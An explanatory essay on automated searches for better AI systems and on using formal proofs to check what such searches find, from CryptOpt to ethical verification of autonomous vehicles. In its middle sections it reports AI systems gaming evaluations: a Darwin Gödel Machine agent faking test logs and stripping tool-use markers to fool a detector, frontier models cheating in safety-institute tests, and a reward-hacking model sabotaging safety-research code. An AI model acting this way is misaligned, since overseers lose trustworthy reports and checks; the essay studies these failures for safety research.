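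Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own systems. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one of the system's scheduling rules recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and a faster matrix routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing cached data in two days, whereas earlier work of this kind took people months. So AI systems are already speeding up the development of their successors, although a 1% saving in training time is small.

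Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on a wider range of mathematical problems, 67 in all. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. Setting up a problem typically took up to a few hours, and on one easy problem the language-model calls needed to beat the published record cost a few dollars. They found it very good at constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find, but thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

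AlphaEvolve's results depend heavily on how much help it gets from people. In one problem, the goal is to find a small set of points in a q × q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. (Lines here are defined using the arithmetic of finite fields.) Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q points. When told that it was possible to leave out about q^1.5, it came close to that immediately and later matched it. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is the difference between leaving out about 94,000 points and about a million. Georgiev and colleagues also found that experts on a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did.

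*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts worked for many months to discover hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would lead the search to valid solutions. Setup probably took them much longer than a few hours because they had to work out what to measure, whereas many of the 67 mathematical problems came with a number to maximise. Nobody has a ready-made score for intelligence, so anyone searching for intelligent systems would also have to work out what to measure.

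The method doesn't depend on Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### A learning rule that no one wrote

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with rewards for success. A learning rule determines how the agent changes after each experience, and for decades researchers wrote these rules by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a rule found by automated search. A separate neural network takes in the agent's experience and outputs targets for how the agent's actions and predictions should change. The search adjusts this network so that the agents it trains earn more reward.

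Disco57, one version of the learning rule found by automated search, scored 13.86 on a standard set of 57 Atari games, where 1 is the level of a human player, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). No rule designed by hand had done as well. The search had used the same Atari games to find the rule, so its success on other games, such as those in ProcGen, is better evidence that the rule is generally useful. About five years earlier, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) found a rule using only toy problems, and its Atari results were merely respectable.

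People still supplied the network designs, the games and the general form of the rule. The search used gradient descent instead of relying on scores alone. The resulting rule is a set of learned weights rather than a readable formula. A proof about an agent trained this way would have to account for learned components in both the agent and the rule that trained it.

### Searches and AI researchers in 2026

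The Darwin Gödel Machine chose parents by a fixed formula, which its successors have changed or made editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be, because an agent that scores well may still be bad at producing improved versions. Another, Hyperagents, lets the system edit the procedure that makes the modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in several domains. Letting a system rewrite more of its own search would complicate certification, because less of the search would stay fixed for a certificate to describe.

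*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a June 2026 review, collects results from the first half of that year. The simplest comes from autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if one measure of accuracy improves. The agent kept about 20 of 700 edits. Together they cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%, and they also improved a model with twice as many layers. In a larger commercial example, the company Poetiq used search to write the code around a model. This code raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a hard programming benchmark from 78.6% to 90.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 93.9% with the same code.

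Agents did much worse when they had to do more of the job themselves. The Meta-Agent Challenge gave AI systems a day to build a working agent from scratch, and only five of 39 set-ups beat a simple baseline written by a human engineer. In PostTrainBench, where agents carried out the later stages of training a language model, the best run averaged 23% of the human baseline, though the agents beat human experts on the one subtask with a completely clear score. These results are from early in a year of rapid progress, so the percentages have probably risen since, but the gap between tasks with and without a clear score may not have closed.

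The most capable AI systems still come from ordinary research at large companies, but AI does more and more of that research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's August risk report, Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. Anthropic believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

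Claude's research judgement has improved too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had at difficult points in real research sessions. It succeeded 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another experiment, Claude worked alone on a research problem and closed most of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. But its solution did not carry over to Anthropic's production systems, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

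This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can speed up the search for better AI, and none of it depends on proofs. The search is only partly automated, because people still decide what to look for and what counts as success.

### High scores for the wrong thing

Joel Lehman and dozens of other digital evolution researchers collected anecdotes from their field, including the GenProg cases, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In another, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast. Some grew very tall and fell over, which gave them a high speed for as long as the test lasted.

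Charles Ofria's case resembles a safety test more closely. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms soon evolved to recognise the test environment and not copy themselves there. When he changed the test so that they could not tell it apart from their normal surroundings, they evolved to use their speed-up at random, only part of the time, so some passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. Blind selection alone produced this behaviour, which looks just like deceiving an examiner, in tiny programs with no understanding of anything.

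Language models find such gaps more quickly. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that checked a condition, such as a function never being negative, only at a finite number of points. Import AI (2025) describes a search by the company Sakana AI for faster programs to run on graphics chips. Sakana AI reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but an outside user noticed that some of the winning programs cheated the evaluation.

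*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a paper on a system that Sakana AI helped to build, reports that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log in which it appeared to have run and passed its tests, when it had run none. The log then became part of what the agent read, so it went on as if its code worked.

The researchers tried to fix this with another search, in which the score rewarded agents for not making up tool use. They had the agent's code add special markers whenever a tool really ran, then checked for those markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications by removing the markers, against its instructions, so the detector found nothing. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more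 common when the code was visible. They caught the perfect scorer because the archive records every change and people read it.

Cheating is also common among recent agents that are taking a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to cheat by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. AISI points out that a model that exploits a task in this way may appear to have a capability it has not demonstrated.

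*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes from 2026 benchmarks that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly, and NIST, the US standards agency, thinks cheating may increase with capability. Measured rates include only detected cheating, and NIST warns that its own tool for reading transcripts may miss cases. A model that cheats subtly could therefore get the same score as one that rarely cheats, which is the problem Ofria had.

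### The agent that ignored the coin

The criterion had a gap in all of these cases, but goal misgeneralisation, which condoms illustrate in human evolution, can occur without one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right end of every training level.

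The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had led to the same rewards on every level, so training did not favour either goal. When the researchers moved the coin in even a few per cent of training levels, the failure became much rarer. This remedy is easy, but someone must first notice that the coin is always in the same place.

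The agent's skill carried over to the new levels, but its aim did not. Although the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests are good evidence that its agents' coding ability extends to new models and tasks, they don't check for this kind of failure, so an agent with the wrong aim could pass them just as well.

Another experiment shows a related effect in a large language model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.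 So two models can be rewarded for the same behaviour and still behave very differently elsewhere. Moving the coin exposes such a difference in CoinRun, but people testing a language model have to guess which new situations to try.

### What a stricter criterion would have caught

Mathematics is the easiest case for formal verification. A proof that a function is never negative covers every point, including those a test skips. Correct but trivial solutions would still pass, and Georgiev and colleagues found that their search tended towards them.

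Requiring a proof that each graphics-chip program gives the same output as the original on every input would have caught those that skipped part of the work. Speed would still have to be measured, however, and a program that interfered with the timing could be proved correct and still receive a false score. Sims could have required his creatures to keep moving after they first hit the ground. That would have ruled out falling over, but someone would still have to notice each new trick before they could forbid it.

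Ofria's organisms are a better example of how proofs could help. Requiring a proof that an organism never copies itself faster than its parent, whatever its inputs and random choices, would have prevented both ways the organisms got around Ofria's limit. But the proof would cover only copying speed, because that was all Ofria was trying to limit.

The simplest fix for the Darwin Gödel Machine is to keep the record of tool use somewhere the agent cannot write. A certificate based on that record would have exposed the fake test log and made removing the markers pointless, but it would not have shown that the tests were any good. The second search gave part of its score for using a tool every time the agent called the model, and an agent could earn that part without faking anything by running a useless command each time.

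A proof that an agent cannot reach a benchmark's answers or scoring code would rule out the crudest cheating. Whether other behavior counts as cheating depends on what the evaluators meant. NIST counts an agent as cheating if it uses information that would not be available in the realistic setting the test is meant to imitate. To prove that an agent never does this, someone would first have to list what information is available in that setting.

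Stricter scoring on CoinRun's training levels would not have changed the result, because the agent did collect the coins. A proof would have had the same problem as with contraception. The claim "The agent reaches the coin in every level the game can generate" could be true of this agent as long as the game always puts the coin at the end. "The agent reaches the coin wherever it is" is false, but nobody would have tried to prove it without first realising that the coin's position might change. Similarly, if every level in the specification had a yellow coin, an agent that was actually pursuing yellow things could pass.

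## Experiments in which a proof checks what the search finds

CryptOpt, the code search that Chlipala uses as his main example, uses a proof to check the winning program. Its programs do the arithmetic behind encrypted web connections. A wrong digit can create a security hole, but the code also runs so often that people want it to be as fast as possible. For decades, experts made it fast by writing it by hand, nearly one processor instruction at a time.

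### From a general proof to fast code

CryptOpt builds on an older project, Fiat Cryptography, which generates verified code without search. Encryption often involves multiplying numbers of about 256 bits and taking the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Most processors handle only 64 bits at a time, so a program must split each number into several pieces, and the best way to split it depends on the prime and the processor. Programmers used to write out the steps for each combination, and anyone who wanted a proof had to verify each version separately. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, mention an earlier project that needed 27 times as many annotations for one prime as for a smaller one, even though the method and the reason it works were the same.

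Fiat Cryptography proves the general method once. It treats a number as a list of digits, lowest first, so in ordinary decimals 345 is the list 5, 4, 3 and 172 is 2, 7, 1. Adding them position by position gives 7, 11, 4, which stands for 7 + 110 + 400 = 517. An oversized digit like 11 does no harm, because carrying can wait. The theorem about addition is

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b) for all lists a and b,

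and its proof uses induction on lists, like the proof for insertion sort. The compiler then fills in a particular prime and a particular number of digits, simplifies the lists away, and works out how large each intermediate result can get so that it fits in the space reserved for it. Proofs cover these steps as well, so a new prime needs very little new proof work. Erbsen and colleagues generated code for 80 primes.

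Google put some of this code into the cryptography library that Chrome uses, and by 2019 about half of browsers' secure connections worldwide relied on it. *Fiat Cryptography*, a later set of slides about the project, puts the share at "probably over 95%". But the output was C code, which an unverified compiler still had to translate into processor instructions, and the best handwritten instructions were faster.

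*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) replaces that last compiler with a search. The search starts from a random but correct translation of the Fiat Cryptography program. Each mutation either swaps an instruction for another that does the same job or moves an operation earlier or later, as far as its data dependencies allow. The search times the old and new versions on the actual processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower. For each routine, it tries 1,000 mutations from each of 20 starting points, then continues the best of these runs for another 180,000 mutations.

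Kuepper and colleagues found running time surprisingly hard to measure, even though it is a very clear fitness criterion. Random noise in the timings could make the search switch back and forth between equally good programs, so they ran both versions many times in random order and compared the medians.

After the last mutation, a checker compares the winning program with the Fiat Cryptography program. It runs both on symbols instead of numbers, so that each output becomes a formula, and rewrites the formulas into a standard form. For example, if one program computes (a + b) + c and the other computes (c + a) + b, both become a + b + c. If all the formulas match, the programs give the same outputs on every input. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Rocq (then called Coq) that the checker is sound, so nobody has to trust the search. The checker can reject a correct program because it has only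 a limited set of rewriting rules, but the team designed it to recognise every change the search can make, so a correct winner should pass.

Across ten types of processor, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang, two standard compilers. Its multiplication routine for P-256, a widely used standard, ran 2.6 times as fast as GCC's, but its code for two of the larger routines was 2 or 3% slower than GCC's. When Kuepper and colleagues put CryptOpt's routines into two versions of a full cryptographic operation that experts had written by hand, one version became about 1% faster and the other about 1% slower.

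The search did best on the three newest Intel processors, where it contributed to the fastest implementations of both cryptographic standards tested. Human experts have to rework their code for each new chip, but CryptOpt only has to run again, which takes 20 to 40 hours for all 18 routines.

The browser figures are for Fiat Cryptography, and Kuepper and colleagues don't report that any browser uses code found by CryptOpt. The large-scale deployment is therefore evidence that verified code generation works in practice, while the evidence for combining proofs with search comes from CryptOpt, a successful research prototype.

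### What the proof decided

CryptOpt's fitness criterion is running time. The proof is a condition for acceptance, meaning a requirement that a candidate either meets or fails. If t(p) is the running time of program p, and r is the reference program from Fiat Cryptography, the search tries to

minimise t(p), subject to p(x) = r(x) for every input x.

The checker gives the same result for every correct program, regardless of the program's speed, and Kuepper and colleagues run it only on the final output.

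Running the proof checker on every candidate would have made the search much slower. The search takes 20 to 40 hours to try 3.6 million mutations if it handles the routines one after another, or a few hundredths of a second per mutation. Checking one version of P-256 multiplication takes about a second, so checking all 200,000 would take 59 hours for that routine alone. The slowest routine to check takes 315 seconds, so 200,000 checks would take two years. Chlipala describes proof checking as the nearly instant test that makes a search fast, but in his own example it is slower than timing the code.

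Formal reasoning did help the search in another way, by limiting it to mutations that are supposed to preserve what the program computes. The search therefore doesn't spend time on programs that give wrong answers. An older tool called STOKE makes arbitrary changes and combines correctness and speed into one score. Kuepper and colleagues tried it on the same routines. It failed to write a correct one from scratch in more than three days, and when it tried to improve existing code, it usually ran out of time or broke the program. The one time it succeeded, its code was 73% slower than CryptOpt's. The comparison favors CryptOpt because STOKE was designed for much shorter programs, but the restricted mutations are a large part of why CryptOpt can handle routines with hundreds of instructions.

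A proof can also rank candidates if the statement being proved includes the quantity of interest. Denali, a tool from 2002, used a solver to refute claims such as "no program can compute this function in at most eight cycles", and adjusted the number of cycles until it found the fastest program. Its proofs did measure speed, but Denali worked only on very short programs and needed a mathematical model of the processor. CryptOpt instead times programs on real hardware because such models are inaccurate.

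### Searching without a reference program

The reference program specifies the right answer for every input in advance, so selection for speed cannot change the answers. CryptOpt's theorem doesn't cover timing, so selection could still introduce a timing leak like the email server's, for example by skipping a step whenever a secret digit is zero. Kuepper and colleagues rule out such leaks by arguing separately that none of the allowed mutations can make the sequence of steps depend on a secret.

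Nobody has a reference program for intelligence. An existing AI system could serve as one, but a proof of equivalence would guarantee that the new system gives the same answers as the old one. The new system might be usefully faster or cheaper, but it would be no more capable. A search for a more capable system needs a weaker condition, such as the rule that a shopping agent never exceeds its credit limit. A huge variety of agents meet that condition, and the search selects among them by the fitness criterion alone.

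The case for Chlipala's idea is stronger in fields where a machine can check answers exactly. A search could make a proof checker part of its fitness criterion by scoring each candidate on how many of 1,000 theorems it can prove. Each verdict would still be a yes or no, but the total would be a graded score, and a candidate could not raise it with proofs that merely look convincing. The same would work for writing programs that meet given specifications. Such a search would select for skill at proofs and programming, but it is an open question how much general intelligence would come with that skill. Two candidates with equal skill but different aims would also get the same score.

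### Code from strangers

Chlipala also wants proofs so that agents that distrust each other can share what they find. This is the original purpose of proof-carrying code.

The user of the code first announces the property it requires, for instance that a program never writes outside its own memory. The producer sends a program together with a proof. The user's software derives from the code a statement that would have to be true for the program to have the property, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The producer therefore can't substitute a proof about another program. If a third party tampers with the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still has the property.

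Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 worked in a similar way, although the agents were cooperating. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of it using a platform called Prove2Me, which stores each intermediate theorem separately from its proof. Agents could use a theorem without reading its proof, because Lean had checked the proof. The finished proof uses 29,511 such theorems.

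Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports some of the agents' mistakes. One agent abandoned its planned argument after another pointed out that it relied on a false claim. The checker kept errors like this out of the final proof, but it could not judge whether a statement was worth proving. Before starting on a statement, the agents usually had others check that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. A false statement would only have wasted their time, since nobody could have proved it, but a true statement that was weaker than its author intended would have passed the checker.

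A rival developer could similarly send a component that has the required property but is useless, or harmful in a way the property allows. The recipient would still have to measure whether the component made its agent more capable. A proof that the component cannot reach the network or other files would at least make it safer to test.

### AI systems that write the proofs

Language models were already fairly good at finding proofs about programs in 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine of them on "vericoding", in which a model has to write a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification.

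The results depended heavily on the verification language. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 solved 76.4% in Dafny, whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, but 30.7% in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust. At least one of the nine models succeeded on 87.3% of the Dafny tasks and 46.8% of the Verus tasks. On a separate collection of 4,006 tasks in Lean, GPT-5 solved 38.0% and the next best model 12.7%. When a description in ordinary English was added, GPT-5's scores fell to 68.8% in Dafny and 22.4% in Verus.

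Models do better when the program already exists. In DafnyBench, they only have to add the hints that the verifier needs to complete a proof, and Claude Opus succeeded in 89.2% of 782 tasks. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes such repair work from writing verified programs from scratch. It also uses Dalek Bench, a benchmark that requires Lean proofs inside an existing code base. This setting is closer to what an automated search would need, since a new candidate would usually depend on a lot of other code.

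The 2025 scores are surely out of date, because proof-writing has improved a great deal since then. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. People expected a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, and a mathematician held a five-year grant to produce one, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced one in 11 days. The Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output. A human researcher occasionally set priorities, but the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A separate program confirmed that this line matched the version in Lean's standard mathematical library, so the agents had not proved something easier.

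*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt, in which 1,000 agents running a newer model finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many tokens as the first attempt and produced a proof a seventh as long. Anthropic gave them a head start, with 60 statements to aim for and 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt. The short time also partly reflects the size of the team, since the agents' total running time was more than three years.

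An even longer proof followed in October. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The Lean version had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, and the work also turned up many small errors. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formalization of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Other proofs can now import its results, so later work in that field should be easier.

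Chlipala named the difficulty of finding proofs as one of his two hurdles, and these results suggest that this difficulty is decreasing quickly. They don't remove it, because in each case people had already written out an argument and had good reason to believe the conclusion. AI systems can also find new arguments, and Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. But a program that a search has just found may not have the desired property. If an agent works for a day without finding a proof, the program may be faulty or the proof may be hard.

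Agents working on a proof also have difficulty judging how much work remains. On the morning of the fifth day of the Fermat project, the agents estimated in their shared plan that one major part, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, would take another one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. A search that had to choose which half-finished proofs should get more computing time would face the same uncertainty about every candidate.

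### The time budget for one candidate

A human generation lasts about 20 years, or 630 million seconds. If evaluating a candidate took only a one-second proof check, an automated search could evaluate 630 million candidates in that time, one after another. But finding each candidate's proof and measuring what the candidate can do also take time.

Real projects provide rough values for both. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced and tested 80 coding agents in two weeks, an average of 4.2 hours per agent. Suppose that proving the desired property of an agent takes as long as the second Fermat run.

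| Step | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Find the proof | 28.7 hours | 87% |
| Build the agent and measure its ability | 4.2 hours | 13% |
| Check the proof | 1 second | less than 0.001% |

The total is about 33 hours per candidate, so the search would evaluate about 5,300 in 20 years instead of 630 million. With tests alone, it would evaluate 42,000, about eight times as many, because finding the proof takes most of the time.

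Fermat's Last Theorem may be a poor guide to how hard such proofs would be. A proof that an agent never opens a network connection might take minutes to find, while nobody knows how to begin proving more ambitious properties. If finding the proof took one minute, measuring ability would take up more than 99% of the total time. The one-second check adds a negligible amount of time in either case. A very long proof would take much longer than a second to check, but still far less time than it took to find.

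Evaluating AI systems will probably take longer as they improve, because the only sure way to learn whether an agent can do a week's work is to let it try. Running tests in parallel helps, but the evaluation still lasts as long as its longest task. The second Fermat run, which tested what a team of agents could do with a new model, took more than a day.

Proofs can save time by ruling out bad candidates before anyone measures them. Let m be the time to measure one candidate, c the time spent trying to prove that it has the property, and f the fraction of candidates rejected after the proof attempt. The average time per candidate is c + (1 − f)m, which is less than m only if c < fm. If measurement takes 4.2 hours and half the candidates are rejected, the proof attempt must take less than 2.1 hours. Even then, the time saved is a benefit only if the rejected candidates were not worth measuring.

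Another option is to prove something only about the winner, as CryptOpt does. Eighty agents at 4.2 hours each take 336 hours, and one Fermat-sized proof would add less than 9% to that. This makes a guarantee practical, but the proof can't guide the search. The winner might also lack the property, and the search would then have to fall back on the runner-up or start again. CryptOpt mostly avoids this risk because its mutations preserve the property from the beginning.

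For some properties, a search for AI agents could also use one proof for many candidates, as Fiat Cryptography does for many primes, by keeping part of the system fixed. For example, every candidate might have to send its purchases through one small program that enforces the credit limit. A single proof about that program, and about the barrier that stops candidates from bypassing it, would then cover all of them, with almost no extra work per candidate.

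## Attempts to write human values as a specification

A credit limit is easy to specify because it only compares two amounts of money. Most of what people want from an AI system is much harder to put into logic, but researchers have made several serious attempts. In all the attempts that led to proofs, people supplied the moral judgement as an input, and researchers then proved that a machine acts on it.

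### An aircraft that picks the least bad option

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that a program controlling an unmanned vehicle always chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". Their earlier paper on the prototype, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, works through the method for an aircraft.

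The aircraft normally follows plans that obey the rules of the air. If those plans fail or run out, a separate planner supplies new ones and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people". People have ranked these concerns in advance, giving graver violations higher numbers. The program compares plans by their gravest violations and uses lesser ones only to break a tie.

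In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land. Landing in a field with overhead power lines risks damage to critical infrastructure (rank 4), objects on the ground (3) and the aircraft itself (1), and breaks a rule on low flying (2). Landing in a field with people in it risks hitting them (5) and breaks the same rule. Landing on an empty public road risks damage to critical infrastructure (4) and also breaks the rule. The program rejects the field with people because no other option has a violation of rank 5. The other two options tie at rank 4, so the program compares their next-worst violations and chooses the road, which has a 2 where the power-line field has a 3.

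For the proof, the researchers used model checking, in which software examines every state a system can reach. They applied it to a scenario in which another aircraft flies straight at this one. The intruder may appear or vanish at any moment, and each evasive plan may work or fail. They checked that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every plan not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

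Because the theorem depends on what the planner believes, the aircraft can land on people the planner overlooked without contradicting the theorem, and the plan will carry no warning. The comparison also doesn't account for how badly a plan violates a concern, so one person in a field counts the same as a crowd. The program would choose a plan with any number of rank-4 violations to avoid a single one of rank 5. The designers made these moral choices when they wrote the comparison rule, and the proof takes that rule as given.

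Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a robot that they and other colleagues verified against Asimov's laws. Another component handled the difficult part, determining which of two or three tasks would keep a human further from danger, and passed the comparison to the robot as input. A model checker tried every combination of such comparisons and confirmed that the robot broke a lower-priority law only when every alternative broke a higher-priority one.

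They also describe a case where the rules themselves were wrong. They gave a smart home the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology which permits some bad side effects but never allows a bad consequence to be the means to a good one. Their model gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. In a fire at night, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. This made a bad consequence the means to a good one, so the house did not evacuate them, even though evacuating them had a total value of +9.

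A program that applied the doctrine perfectly would still have left people in a burning house. The developers could not agree on a remedy at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on, rather than as a means. That works, but the doctrine doesn't determine which description of electricity use is right. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking specific scenarios as well as the implementation, for instance that the house evacuates people in every fire, day or night. This would catch the mistake, provided someone thought to include fires among the scenarios.

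Later research has extended the range of rules. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a logic by Priya and Rao that combines obligation, permission and prohibition with time, which they use to verify fairness and explainability. It also describes a drone study by Ghosh and Smith that accounts for changes in the drone's surroundings. The model checker from the aircraft work is still in use, and according to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), it has the advantage of checking the same code the agent will run. In all of this work, people still decide which actions to forbid.

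### Agreement with a stated reward

A ranking of a few concerns may be enough for emergencies, but an agent that acts all day needs a way to compare any two outcomes. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use reward functions to define value alignment exactly. Let R be the human's reward function and R′ the robot's, and let OPT(R) be the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that earn the most reward under R. The robot is aligned if every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human:

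OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R).

Requiring R′ = R would be too strict, because doubling every reward doesn't change how an agent behaves. But it would be too weak to require only that the human's best policy be optimal for the robot. A robot that assigns zero reward to everything would meet that requirement, because every policy is optimal for it.

To turn the definition into a test, Brown and colleagues assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same measurable features. Call the robot's weights w′. For each state s and action a, let Φ(s,a) be the total amount of each feature to expect if the robot takes action a and then follows the human's best policy. (Later amounts count for less.) The robot passes if, for every action a that is optimal for the human and every action b that is not,

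w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0 in every state s.

This guarantees alignment. If departing from the human's policy at any single step never scores higher under the robot's weights, a standard theorem implies that the policy is also optimal for the robot. Because the inequality is strict, every action the human considers a mistake is also a mistake under the robot's weights.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a garden and chooses only its route. The only features are the numbers of path squares and flowerbed squares it enters. The human's weights are −1 for a path square and −5 for a flowerbed square.

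| Route | Path squares | Flowerbed squares | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the flowerbed | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Across the flowerbed | 2 | 1 | −7 |
| The long way round | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The human prefers to go around the flowerbed. Comparing this route with the one across gives 4w₁′ − w₂′ > 0, and comparing it with the long way gives −4w₁′ > 0. So the robot must give path squares a negative weight and flowerbed squares a weight more than four times as negative. A robot with weights (−1, −10) passes, but one with (−1, −2) fails because it would cross the flowerbed. A robot with weights (0, 0) also fails, because all routes score the same and it might take any of them.

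The test is sound but incomplete. Suppose the human likes two routes equally and dislikes a third, while the robot ranks one of the liked routes first and the other below the disliked one. The robot will always take its top-ranked route, so it is aligned by the definition, but the test rejects it.

The same few inequalities work for any robot of this kind, so the test can be very short. In a small simulated world where a robot had to cross an island without entering the water, two questions were enough: whether it preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and whether it preferred land to water.

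However, the result holds only for the test environment. If going around the flowerbed took nine squares, the human would rather cut across (−7 against −9), but the robot with weights (−1, −10) would still go around (−9 against −12). Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can use two specially built environments to verify approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward function, but only if the tester can build any environment and read the robot's entire policy in it.

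The assumptions about the robot are even more demanding. It has to maximise a reward function based on features the human shares, and it has to answer questions honestly. A language model has no list of reward weights to read off. If the tester can only watch the robot act, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulation in which the human could not state a reward function and only chose between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's choices, accuracy was 72%.

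### Limits on harm

A specification could also leave most of what people want unstated and just limit how much damage a system does. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

P(H | the system acts) − P(H | it does nothing) ≤ ε,

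where H is the harmful outcome and ε the extra risk that people will accept.

People have to decide what nearly every term in the formula means, even though the formula looks precise. For a system that balances an electricity grid, H presumably includes blackouts, but someone has to decide how long and how widespread a blackout must be to count, and whether H includes prices so high that some people can't heat their homes.

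"Doing nothing" is worse. If nobody balanced the grid, it would soon fail, so P(H | it does nothing) is close to 1 and almost any controller passes. A sensible specification would compare the controller with the present operators, but that is a different specification. For a medical system, comparing with doing nothing has the opposite fault, because a system that never treats anyone adds no risk and so meets every limit of this form, much as the empty list met the sorting specification.

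The value of ε means little until someone decides what it applies to. At a risk of one in a million per decision, a system that makes a million decisions a day would cause about one harmful outcome daily. If a thousand systems are each allowed to raise the yearly risk of a blackout by 0.1 percentage points, together they are allowed to raise it by up to 100 points. The total risk also doesn't show who bears it. A controller could make blackouts rarer overall by concentrating them in one village.

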